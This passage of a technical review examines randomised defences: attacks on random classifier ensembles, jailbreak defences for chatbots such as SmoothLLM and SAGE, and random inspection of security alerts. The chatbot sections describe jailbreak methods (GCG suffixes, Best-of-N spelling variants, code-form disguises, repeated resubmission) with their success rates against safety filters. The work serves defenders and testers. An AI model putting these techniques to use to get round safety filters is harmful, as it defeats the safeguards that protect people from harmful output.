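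The problem arises because attackers maximise a smooth loss instead of the error rate, which has no useful gradient because it jumps between values and is flat everywhere else. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) point out in *Lattice Climber Attack* that maximising the average error rate is the correct goal, but maximising the average of a smooth loss may not be. A smooth loss increases when two classifiers become less confident, even if both remain right.

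Before Pinot and colleagues published, *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had warned that an attack on the average of several classifiers "may be arbitrarily ineffective". It also proved that finding the optimal attack is NP-hard in general when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data, even for linear classifiers with two labels.

### Attacking one classifier at a time

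Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative is called ARC, for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Take the classifiers in turn, starting with the one the defender draws most often.
2. Find the direction in which the smallest change would fool the current classifier, and add enough of it to the existing change to do so if possible.
3. Shrink or stretch the result to the permitted size.
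4. Keep the new change only if it does not raise the ensemble's expected accuracy.

For neural networks, ARC approximates each classifier by a linear one near the current image, takes a small step, and repeats. In the first example above, it attacks the first classifier, changes mostly the first pixel, and succeeds half the time.

For linear classifiers with two labels, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if every classifier classifies an image correctly and some allowed change would fool at least one of them, ARC finds such a change. They also prove that PGD on the average loss has no such guarantee. ARC is not guaranteed to find the best change.

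They trained two-network ensembles using Pinot and colleagues' method and attacked them on four datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | First network alone, PGD | First network alone, ARC | Ensemble, PGD on average loss | Ensemble, ARC |
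|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55 | 49.01 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 42.36 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 18.36 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet | 24.33 | 21.03 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

Under the averaged attack, the ensemble seems to be 11 to 15 points more accurate than the first network alone. Switching to ARC lowers the ensemble's accuracy by 14 to 20 points. When ARC attacks both, the ensemble is slightly worse than the single network on three datasets and three points better on SVHN. When the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the change, ARC lowers the ensemble's accuracy by 8 to 15 points compared with the averaged attack, and the ensemble is worse than the single network on all four datasets.

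A tester could have spotted the problem without ARC by attacking each network separately. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD left the first network with 45.66% accuracy and the second with 0%. The defender drew the first about 90% of the time. An attacker could therefore fool the first network on the 54.34% of images where PGD succeeded against it, and the second on the other 45.66%. The ensemble would be right at most 0.1 × 54.34 + 0.9 × 45.66 = 46.5% of the time, so the reported 61.10% overstated its robustness. The same calculation with ARC's single-network results gives at most about 49% for SVHN. ARC's figure of 52.01% was therefore also too high, and the ensemble's apparent advantage on SVHN disappears.

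The averaged attack was adaptive by any normal definition, since it used full knowledge of the networks and their probabilities and was designed for this kind of defence. But its search method was still wrong. On CIFAR-10, when the defender drew the first of the two networks at least 80% of the time, Dbouk and Shanbhag did better with plain PGD on that network alone than with any of the averaged attacks they tried.

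Adding ten random restarts to PGD on the average loss did not strengthen the attack either. The CIFAR-10 ensemble's accuracy was 61.10% without restarts and 62.95% with them. The restarts found changes with a higher average loss, but those changes fooled the ensemble slightly less often.

Training methods that give networks different weaknesses can make this problem worse, because they also make the networks' gradients point in different directions. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained with one such method, DVERGE, choosing among them at random with equal probability. Each network resisted about 87% of the adversarial examples made against the others but none of those made against itself. Robust accuracy was 43.36% under the averaged attack and 14.88% under ARC.

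Mixing networks that were each already robust did help slightly. Drawing at random from eight independently trained networks, each about 62% robust, improved robust accuracy under ARC by less than three points.

ARC can also miss attacks that averaging finds. In the example with scores 1 − *d*₁ and 1 − *d*₂, raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.45 lets a change split equally between the two pixels fool both classifiers. ARC first puts the whole change into the first pixel. It then moves most of the change to the second pixel, which fools the second classifier but makes the first one correct again. Its final success rate is one half, although the equal split achieves 1. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues varied the angle between two linear classifiers and found that ARC and averaging each did better over part of the range. Their newer attack is better at fooling several classifiers at once. A careful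 tester would run all of these attacks, including those on single networks, and keep the most damaging result for each image.

### When a fixed classifier does as well

Better attacks showed that particular ensembles were weak, but they left open whether a well-made ensemble could be worth having. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact condition. For each image, add up the probabilities of all the classifiers that an attacker could fool individually. Then subtract the largest total probability that the attacker could fool with one change. They call the difference the matching penny gap, and prove that

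error of the mixture = average error of its members − average gap,

with all errors measured under attack. Mixing beats the best member only if the gap outweighs the cost of sometimes drawing a worse one.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's CIFAR-10 ensemble fails this test. It uses its first network 90% of the time and its second, which the attacker could always fool, 10% of the time. The first network's accuracy under ARC is 42.36%, so the members' weighted average is 0.9 × 42.36 = 38.1%. The ensemble scored 40.7%, a gap of about 2.6 points. It needed a gap of 4.2 points just to match the first network, so adding the second network lowered accuracy.

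If there are only two labels, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues prove that some fixed classifier always does at least as well as a random one. To see why, let *p* be the probability that the random classifier answers +1 to a given input. For each threshold *t* from 0 to 1, we can build a fixed classifier that answers +1 whenever *p* is above *t*. If an image's correct label is +1, the attacker's best move against the random classifier and every fixed one is to make *p* as small as possible. If the smallest achievable *p* is 0.3, the random classifier is wrong on that image 70% of the time, and the 70% of fixed classifiers with thresholds above 0.3 are always wrong on it. The same reasoning works for the other label. The random classifier's error rate is therefore the average of the fixed classifiers' error rates, so at least one fixed classifier must do at least as well as the random one.

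Meunier and colleagues' example shows this. Thresholds below ½ give an error rate of 1, while those above ½ give a classifier that answers −1 whatever the input, with an error rate of ½. The average is ¾, the mixture's error rate. The mixture therefore improves on the two original classifiers but has a higher error rate than always answering −1.

A weighted vote is the fixed replacement for a random ensemble. For classifiers that add noise to the input, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a related method, a majority vote over copies with noise drawn in advance. Both votes run many classifiers on each input, so randomness may still be worth using to save computation. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), compared random and fixed ensembles of four networks on CIFAR-100. Under the ARC attack, the random ensemble had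 a robust accuracy of 26.90% and used 1.1 billion operations per image. The fixed ensemble had 26.50% and used 4.4 billion. A single network had 24.15%. The random ensemble's true robust accuracy may be lower, because ARC can miss changes that fool several networks at once.

The two-label result also depends on what the attacker wants and can do. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies people who change their details to get a better decision from a classifier. It finds conditions under which the best random classifier beats the best fixed one, though regulation may limit random decisions in some fields.

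With three or more labels, randomness can help even against an attacker who pays no price. Suppose three images, of a cat, a dog and a fox, are so similar that the attacker can turn any two of them into the same picture, but not all three. A fixed classifier that protects the cat must label both the cat–dog picture and the cat–fox picture "cat", which leaves the dog and the fox exposed. It can protect only one image in three. Now take two classifiers:

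| Picture | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | cat | dog |
| Dog–fox | dog | fox |
| Fox–cat | fox | cat |

The attacker can fool either classifier on all three images. But if the defender draws one by coin toss, every attack fails half the time, so robust accuracy is 50%, compared with 33% for the best fixed classifier.

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) analyses such cases for data made up of discrete points and concludes that randomness can play a crucial role. It is less clear how often these cases arise in practice. Meunier and colleagues note that an optimal fixed classifier always exists if the classes are far enough apart. When the attacker can change each pixel by only 3%, few photographs of different things are likely to be too close to meet that condition. The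 advantage of randomness also depends on the attacker having only one attempt. With two attempts and a fresh draw for each, the random pair's robust accuracy falls to 25%, while the fixed classifier's stays at one in three.

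## Chatbot defences that alter prompts at random

A chatbot normally samples each word from a probability distribution, so even without a safeguard, the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. A safeguard that alters the prompt at random adds a second source of randomness. An attacker who tries again may benefit from either source, and a tester has to work out which one did the helping.

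### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomised smoothing from images to text. It exploits a weakness in GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to find a string of apparent gibberish. Adding the string to a harmful request often makes the model comply. GCG's strings worked 98% of the time on the chatbot Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, but some kinds of alteration cut these rates to below 1% by changing just 10% of a string's characters.

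SmoothLLM exploits this fragility in three steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt and randomly change a set percentage of the characters in each.
2. Run the chatbot on every copy, and use an automatic judge to label each response as harmful or safe.
3. Return a response from the majority side, counting a tie as safe.

Suppose an attack string stops working once *k* of its characters have changed, and let α be the probability that this happens in one copy. The copies are independent, so the defence succeeds with probability

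Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed over every *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*,

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*.

If a 20-character prompt ends with a ten-character attack string, and the defence changes two characters at random in each copy, both changes miss the string with probability 10/20 × 9/19, or about 0.24. At least one change therefore hits the string with probability of about 0.76, and both hit it with probability of about 0.24.

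| Changes needed to break the attack | One copy | Three copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 24% | 14% | 6% |

As with noisy copies of an image, voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so if an attack usually survives in a single altered copy of the prompt, voting helps it succeed.

SmoothLLM was therefore well suited to stopping GCG. With random character replacement and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. SmoothLLM also halved the success rate of PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it was not designed for that attack, in which a second language model writes fluent prompts and revises them after each failure. The defence required *N* times as many model runs and somewhat reduced quality. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

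### Adaptive tests of SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG can't compute gradients through random character changes, so they ran it on a differentiable imitation of SmoothLLM and tested the resulting strings on the real defence. These strings did no better than those from ordinary GCG. But they were still searching for gibberish suffixes, which they already knew to be fragile.

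*Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a different type of prompt and scored each candidate on several randomly altered copies. This is the text counterpart of expectation over transformation, but it needs only the model's output scores, not gradients. In its strongest setting, the attack succeeded on at least 80% of 50 target requests against Llama 2 defended by SmoothLLM, for each of the three kinds of character change.

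An attacker who sees only the chatbot's responses may gain less from adapting. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran PAIR directly against SmoothLLM on Vicuna, and it succeeded 60% of the time. Prompts that PAIR had prepared against the undefended model succeeded 52% of the time against SmoothLLM and 98% without it. SmoothLLM therefore still gave some protection, but PAIR makes few queries, and a longer search might have succeeded more often.

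Fluent prompts that people share online are another problem. They rely on the meaning of the whole text, so a few misspellings make little difference. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tried 100 of these prompts, none adapted to the defence, on six newer open models. The average success rate was 13.33% without SmoothLLM and 15.17% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. On Phi-4, the rate rose from 24% without SmoothLLM to 38% with it.

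Even for GCG, the calculation's assumption that attacks always fail once *k* characters change is too strict. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that the success rate declines gradually as more characters change. For one kind of change on Llama 2, they fitted the curve 0.292e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013, which falls below 5% at *k* = 6. They instead assume that an attack has at most probability ε of succeeding after *k* or more characters change. With *k* = 6, ε = 0.05 and ten copies, they calculate that SmoothLLM stops at least 95% of such attacks.

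That guarantee has a gap because the 5% is an average over many attack strings, while the vote uses altered copies of a single string. If a few strings survive almost every alteration, they will also survive the vote, and an adaptive attacker would look for them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt.

The guarantee also covers only one submission. In the example above, ten copies fail to stop the weaker attack about 1.5% of the time. If SmoothLLM makes new random changes for each submission, then by the resubmission formula for image classifiers, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

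### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed how effective repeated attempts can be against a chatbot's safeguards. The paper's attack program made random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, submitted each variant, and stopped at the first harmful answer. It needed no gradients or scores and did not learn from failed attempts.

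The test used 159 target requests and counted the attack as successful on a request if any attempt got a harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. With random variants of each request, the attack succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50% within 100 attempts, at a total cost of $9, and 89% within 10,000.

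Hughes and colleagues fitted the results with a power law, −log(success rate) = *aN*^(−*b*), where *N* is the number of attempts. The two figures for Claude give *b* ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(success rate). The curve gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts. They also fitted such curves to the first 1,000 text attempts and projected them to 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

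These models are now old, and the formula may not hold over a wider range. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested five small open models and found that the exponent changes as *N* grows. His alternative statistical model assumes that some requests are harder to jailbreak than others, and it predicted results at 10,000 attempts from data on the first 100. A tester can use a power law to interpolate, but should be careful about using it to predict how a system will behave under a much larger attack.

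The attack benefited from randomness in both the prompts and the model's replies. With 500 attempts, random variants succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resubmitting the plain text, depending on the model. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and when Hughes and colleagues set it to zero, the success rate on text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. Successful variants worked only about 30% of the time when resubmitted at the normal temperature.

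### Fresh decisions and fresh answers

With a filter in front of the model, another attempt can help in two ways: the filter may make a different decision, or the model may give a different answer. Suppose a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text and lets through half of all variants of a request. The model answers a variant that gets through harmfully 40% of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

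If a prompt has a 0.5 chance of passing the filter and a 0.4 chance of succeeding once it passes, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. At least one of ten different variants succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the filter always makes the same decision on the same text, at least one of ten submissions of that text succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or about 50%. Resubmitting the text doesn't get the attacker a new filter decision, but it can still get a new answer if the filter lets the text through. If the filter instead makes a new random decision every time, the probability for ten submissions of the same text is also about 89%.

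Zhang, Liu and colleagues studied this difference in *Depth, Not Breadth* (July 2026). They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, making 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests in every condition. The main defence was SAGE, which adds an instruction telling the model to judge whether a request is harmful before answering it. The instruction is fixed, but the verdict is random because the model samples it together with the answer in a single response.

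The table compares SAGE with LlamaGuard-3-8B, a separate model that blocks requests it classifies as harmful. The attacks either sent the same text repeatedly or varied it, and some disguised the request as a code-completion task. Each figure is the number of requests, out of 100, on which the attack succeeded at least once against Llama-3.1-8B.

| Form of the request | Text across attempts | No defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard |
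|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Same | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random character changes | Varied | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Paraphrases | Varied | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Code | Same | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Code | Varied | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Against LlamaGuard, varying the code-form request raised the total from 13 to 57, since every new text gave the attacker another try at getting past the classifier. Against SAGE, variation added only seven requests, which could be due to chance. The disguise raised the total there from 7 to 67, even though the attacker sent the same text every time.

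A defender might try to remove the variation by converting every prompt to a standard form. Zhang and colleagues built a normaliser that standardised letters, capitals and spacing, but all 100 character-changed variants of a typical request remained distinct. Even a perfect normaliser would leave the second gain. Zhang and colleagues also placed the normaliser in front of another classifier and sent one fixed code-form text. On the first attempt, the attack broke 53% as many requests as it did without a defence, and over 100 attempts it broke 61% as many.

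### Why SAGE weakens with repetition

On a single attempt, the code-form attack beat SAGE only 4.69% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Each further attempt draws a new verdict and a new answer, and the attacker needs only one response in which both go wrong.

To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature of the target model from 1 to 0, which removes most of the randomness. They also tested SelfDefend, which asks a separate model for the verdict and always runs that model at temperature 0. The table shows how many of the 100 requests the fixed code-form attack broke within 100 attempts, first at temperature 1 and then at 0.

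| Target model | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

(SAGE's 59 on Llama-3.1-8B differs from the earlier 67 because this round used a corrected version of the attack.)

Removing the randomness helped SAGE far more than it helped the undefended models, as we would expect if repeated verdicts accounted for much of the attacker's gain. Temperature also affects other model behaviour, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the verdict. On the 70B model, the difference between SAGE and SelfDefend was within the margin of error.

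SAGE also depends on whether the model acts on its own judgement. With SAGE, Qwen and Gemma refused 97.3% of code-form attempts, while Llama-3.1-8B refused only 33.3%, often writing the requested analysis but then not refusing.

Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate, deterministic step. This stops an attacker from getting a new verdict by resending the same text, but the LlamaGuard results show that new texts can still get through. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the step would refuse harmless requests or how much time it would add. They also suggest combining a classifier with SAGE, since each resists an attack that beats the other. Nobody has tested that combination against the varied code-form attack, which beats each one alone.

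### One attempt and N attempts

Defences can rank differently by the attacker's success rate after one attempt than after *N* attempts. On Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and LlamaGuard stopped 95.6%. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker had succeeded on 12 requests under SAGE and 10 under LlamaGuard. SAGE's large advantage on single attempts had disappeared, and the two-request difference is too small to show which defence is better.

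The same thing happened to SemanticSmooth, a defence that does alter prompts at random. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes how it replaces SmoothLLM's character changes with rewrites such as paraphrases and summaries, then takes a vote. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the code-form attack's success rate per attempt from 49.95% to 32.55%, but the number of requests broken within 100 attempts fell by only two, even though the researchers had given its internal judge the undisguised request, which a real defender would not have. It did better on Gemma, where the number of requests broken fell from 97 to 54.

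A tester can't reliably calculate the share of requests broken over many attempts from the average success rate per attempt, or the reverse. Against SAGE on Qwen, the code-form attack succeeded in an average of 1.77% of attempts. If every request had that same chance of breaking, 100 attempts at each would break about 83% of them. The actual figure was 22%, because the successes were concentrated in a few requests. On Gemma, the average was only 0.22%, an eighth of Qwen's, yet 100 attempts at each request broke 15%.

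A report on a random system therefore has to give *N*, and preferably the whole curve. Testers can get the curve from a single batch of attempts. If *s* of *M* recorded attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *N* of them includes a success is

1 − C(*M* − *s*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*).

For example, if two of 100 attempts at a request succeed, a random sample of *N* = 10 of those attempts has a 19% chance of including at least one success. Averaging this chance over all requests gives the success rate at *N* attempts.

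The report also needs to define a successful attack. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates the share of attacks that pass a filter from the share that also produce a harmful answer. The seriousness of the answer matters too. Of the 67 requests that succeeded against SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, only 24 yielded operationally useful details.

Finally, the *N* attempts have to be independent. In an early version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues sent the same code-form text 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so they had in effect recorded one attempt 100 times. They now recommend counting the distinct responses to each request. A low count may mean that the attempts were repeats, though a filter that always returns the same refusal also produces a low count.

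## Random inspection of security alerts

A company's detectors may raise thousands of alerts an hour, most of them about harmless activity, and its security team has time to examine only some of them. A company that flags more chatbot conversations than its staff can read has the same problem. An attack succeeds if nobody examines any of the alerts it sets off. If the team picks alerts at random, the safeguard is both random and hidden, because the attacker cannot see which alerts the team has picked. The attacker therefore learns less from each attempt than someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot, who can read its answer and try again.

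Much of the theory comes from research on police patrols, where officers also have to decide what to leave unguarded.

### What the attacker knows

In an invented example, a team can examine one of two alerts each hour, and an attacker launches one attack each hour. Attack X sets off the first alert and costs the company 6 if the team misses it. Attack Y sets off the second alert and costs 3 if missed. If the team examines the first alert with probability *p* and the second otherwise, the expected loss is 6(1 − *p*) from X and 3*p* from Y. These are equal at *p* = 2/3, where the company loses 2 on average whichever attack it faces. If the team chose by coin toss, the attacker could cause an average loss of 3 by always using X. The attacker could cause the same loss with Y if the team always examined the first alert.

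An attacker who has watched the team for months might know that *p* = 2/3 without knowing which alert the team will examine next. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a mixed strategy and the attacker responds to it. In a simultaneous game, the attacker knows neither the probabilities nor which alert the team will examine. The team should use *p* = 2/3 in both games. In the simultaneous game's equilibrium, the attacker chooses X one time in three, so the team loses 2 on average whichever alert it examines.

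But if the attacker can see the current draw, they use Y whenever the team examines the first alert and X whenever it examines the second. The expected loss is then 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 4 at *p* = 2/3. A good mixture can therefore be worse than a good fixed rule if the draw leaks, since the team would lose only 3 by always examining the first alert.

### When both games call for the same defence

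In any finite zero-sum game, the best defence against an attacker who knows the probabilities is also an equilibrium defence against one who doesn't. But real attackers and defenders may value targets differently. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, studied games in which guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts anyone who attacks it, though not necessarily by the same amount. They proved that the best defence for the Stackelberg game is still an equilibrium defence for the simultaneous game if

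- the attacker strikes only one target, and
- a patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group.

A defender who announces the probabilities can use them to steer the attacker towards a less harmful target. If patrols can skip individual targets, the defender can do this while still keeping the attacker's payoff as low as possible, as an equilibrium defence does.

Air marshals can't easily skip targets, because they fly complete tours and have to return to where they started. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a single patrol can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker never wants to attack 3 or 4, and the defender would much rather see an attack on 1 than on 2. If the attacker can observe the probabilities, the defender should split the patrol's time evenly between the two pairs, because guarding the first pair more often would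 lead the attacker to choose target 2. The defender's expected payoff is 9.5. If the attacker can't observe the probabilities, the split can't influence which target they choose, so the defender has no reason to guard 3 and 4. The patrol then always covers 1 and 2, the attacker strikes 2, and the defender's payoff is −2.

Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. When the attacker struck one target and patrols had to cover fixed groups of targets, the Stackelberg defence failed to be an equilibrium defence in fewer than 6% of games. This happened much more often when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once.

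Suppose an attack on one target would be disastrous even if a guard were present. Guarding that target is worthwhile if the attacker can see the probability that each target is guarded and goes elsewhere. If the attacker can't see these probabilities, the defender may do better to put the guard where it would reduce the damage. In one of the examples with two simultaneous attacks, the Stackelberg defence guards the sensitive target two-thirds of the time, while the equilibrium defence never guards it.

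This matters for computer systems, where an attacker can often launch several attacks at once. The team can use one defence for both games if the team's losses match the attacker's gains. Otherwise, it may need to find out whether attackers can learn its probabilities. Korzhyk and colleagues show that a Stackelberg defence that is also an equilibrium defence remains an equilibrium choice when the defender is unsure whether the attacker can observe the probabilities.

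### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport used to open each vehicle checkpoint every other day. In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR, which Pita, Jain and colleagues describe in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008). The program treats the problem as a Stackelberg game with several possible types of attacker, solves for the best probabilities, and draws a schedule from them. If the police can put checkpoints on two of three roads, and one road matters much less than the others, the program might choose the two important roads 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. Each important road then has a checkpoint 85% of the time and the third road 30%.

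Each checkpoint or dog team at the airport covers a single location, so the airport meets Korzhyk and colleagues' condition on patrols. The police therefore don't need to know whether an attacker has been studying their habits, as long as the attacker strikes only one place. Stealing the program would not reveal the schedule. In a trade-press article, *Police behaving predictably*, Milind Tambe, one of ARMOR's developers, compared predicting the schedule from the software and its inputs to predicting the roll of 50 dice.

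The evidence that ARMOR made the airport safer is weak. In the model, three dog teams with ARMOR's weighted schedule did better than six teams that chose terminals with equal probability, but this comparison assumes the model's payoffs are right. Police also made several arrests at checkpoints ARMOR had scheduled, mostly of people carrying weapons in cars. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment.

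### The double oracle algorithm

With two alerts, we can find the right probabilities by hand. Real systems have far too many possible strategies to write out every payoff. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced the double oracle algorithm for such games. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response. The algorithm works as follows:

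1. Start with one strategy for each side.
2. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which each side may use only the strategies found so far. This gives each side a provisional mixture.
3. For each side, search all of its strategies for a best response to the other side's provisional mixture.
4. Add any new strategies to the small game and return to step 2. If neither side has a new one, stop.

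The best responses also show how far the search is from a solution, because they put limits on the value of the full game. The attacker's gain from its best response to the defender's provisional mixture is an upper limit, and the gain from its own provisional mixture against the defender's best response is a lower limit. The search can stop early once the two limits are close enough.

In the earlier example with filters A and B, attack a beats A 90% of the time, b beats B 90% of the time, and c beats either filter 60% of the time. Starting from filter A and attack a, the algorithm runs like this:

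| Round | Filters so far | Attacks so far | Defender's provisional choice | Attacker's success in the small game | New best response | Limits on the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | a | A | 0.9 | filter B | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 2 | A, B | a | B | 0.1 | attack b | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 3 | A, B | a, b | even mixture | 0.5 | attack c | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 4 | A, B | a, b, c | near-even mixture | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |

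The algorithm finds c in round 3 because that is the first time the attacker has to respond to a mixture. A search against a single filter never finds c. Taking turns also fails if each side responds only to the other's latest move. The attacker uses a, the defender switches to B, the attacker switches to b, the defender switches back to A, and the cycle repeats.

McMahan and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium if both sides have finitely many strategies, because at worst the small game grows into the full one. In some games, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game. The algorithm is useful because often most strategies never enter the small game. McMahan and colleagues tested it on a robot crossing a room while an opponent watched with a hidden sensor. On a 54-by-45 grid with 328 possible sensor placements, it took 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds,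 compared with 104.2 seconds to solve the full game directly.

The proof assumes that each oracle finds a true best response. If the attacker's search in round 3 had missed c, the algorithm would have stopped and reported a value of 0.5. The averaged-gradient attacks on random ensembles failed this way. A tester with an imperfect search can show that an attacker could do at least as well as the attacks found, but can't show that no attacker could do better.

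### Deciding which alerts to examine

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) uses the double oracle algorithm to decide which security alerts a team should examine. It models the problem as a zero-sum game between the team and an attacker, played in half-hour periods. In each period, the attacker chooses attacks within a budget, and the team then examines a limited number of alerts. The team catches an attack if it examines at least one alert that the attack set off.

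The attacker in this model knows the team's policy, every alert still waiting, which of those alerts came from their own attacks, and what the team has examined in the past, but not what it will examine in the current period. The team can make its random selection after all the alerts have arrived, so at the time of the attack there is no selection to leak. Tong and colleagues also point out that if the team draws independently in each period, the attacker learns nothing more about the policy from past inspections.

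Suppose that *N* alerts of one type are waiting, *S* of them come from an attack, and the team examines *m* of the *N* at random. The team misses the attack with probability

C(*N* − *S*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*),

and for an attack that sets off several types of alert, we multiply these probabilities together. In Tong and colleagues' data, password guessing sets off 1,230 alerts of a type that also has about 7,200 false alarms per period. Examining just ten alerts of that type catches it about 79% of the time. A web attack sets off six alerts of a type with about 1,600 false alarms, and examining 100 of them catches it only 32% of the time.

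A policy has to specify an action for every possible situation, and there are too many situations to list. Tong and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, as the oracle for each side. To train an attacker, they drew a defence from the current mixture at the start of each practice run, so the attacker learned to do well against the mixture as a whole. They trained defenders the same way. Both sides began by spreading their budgets evenly, and the algorithm usually stopped in fewer than ten rounds.

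They tested the result on network intrusions and credit card fraud:

| | Network intrusion | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CICIDS2017, traffic from a small test network | 284,807 card transactions |
| Types of attack | 7 | 3 |
| False alarms per half hour | about 91,800 | about 96 |
| Alerts the team could examine | 500, 1,000 or 1,500 | 10, 20 or 30 |
| Attacker's usual budget | 120 minutes of effort | 2 units |
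| Rival policies | Even split; built-in priorities | Even split; GAIN; RIO |
| Learned policy's advantage | 50% over the even split | typically at least 25% over every rival |

The advantages are measured by the company's expected loss against an attacker trained to exploit each policy. The network data came from only ten ordinary desktops, so Tong and colleagues multiplied the false alarms by 100 to imitate a larger organisation. The 1,000 inspections could cover only about 1% of the false alarms.

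The built-in priorities came from Suricata, the open-source program that raised the network alerts, and did much worse than splitting inspections evenly between alert types. An attacker could also exploit them. The two top-priority types in the test produced about 48,000 false alarms per half hour, so a team that started with these would use up its inspections before reaching anything else. The team would never catch four of the seven attacks, because they set off no top-priority alerts.

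The learned policy also adapts to the waiting alerts. If an attack sets off several types of alert and one type is rare in that half hour, the defender can catch the attack by examining the few alerts of that type. GAIN and RIO, two earlier game-theoretic methods, set their priorities before seeing the alerts and plan for only one period at a time. Both sometimes did worse than an even split of inspections against an attacker who adapted from one period to the next.

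### Misjudging the attacker

A company rarely knows how much effort an attacker can put in. Tong and colleagues therefore trained the network defence for an attack budget of 120 minutes and tested it against budgets of 60 and 180. It did about 5% worse than a defence trained for the correct budget, but still much better than the rival policies. In the fraud test, misjudging the budget made the defence less than 10% worse. Guessing slightly low was better than guessing high, with a loss of less than 3%, because a defence trained for a stronger attacker did not take full advantage of a weaker one.

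Misjudging what the attacker knows matters less if the real attacker knows less than the modelled one. Because the game is zero-sum, having less information can only reduce the damage an attacker does against a given defence. An attacker who could see the current inspections would be much more dangerous, as in the example with two alerts, but Tong and colleagues did not test this case.

The tests also included attackers who made poor use of what they knew. One spread its budget evenly over all the attacks, and a "greedy" one chose the most damaging attacks within its budget without considering the inspections. The learned policy still did best in the network test. But in the fraud test, RIO did better than the learned policy against the greedy attacker, by 8% with ten inspections and by 13% with 30. With 30 inspections, an attacker who planned properly could make RIO's result nearly 18% worse.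 A company that had tested only with the greedy attacker would have chosen RIO, even though the learned policy was better against an attacker who adapted.

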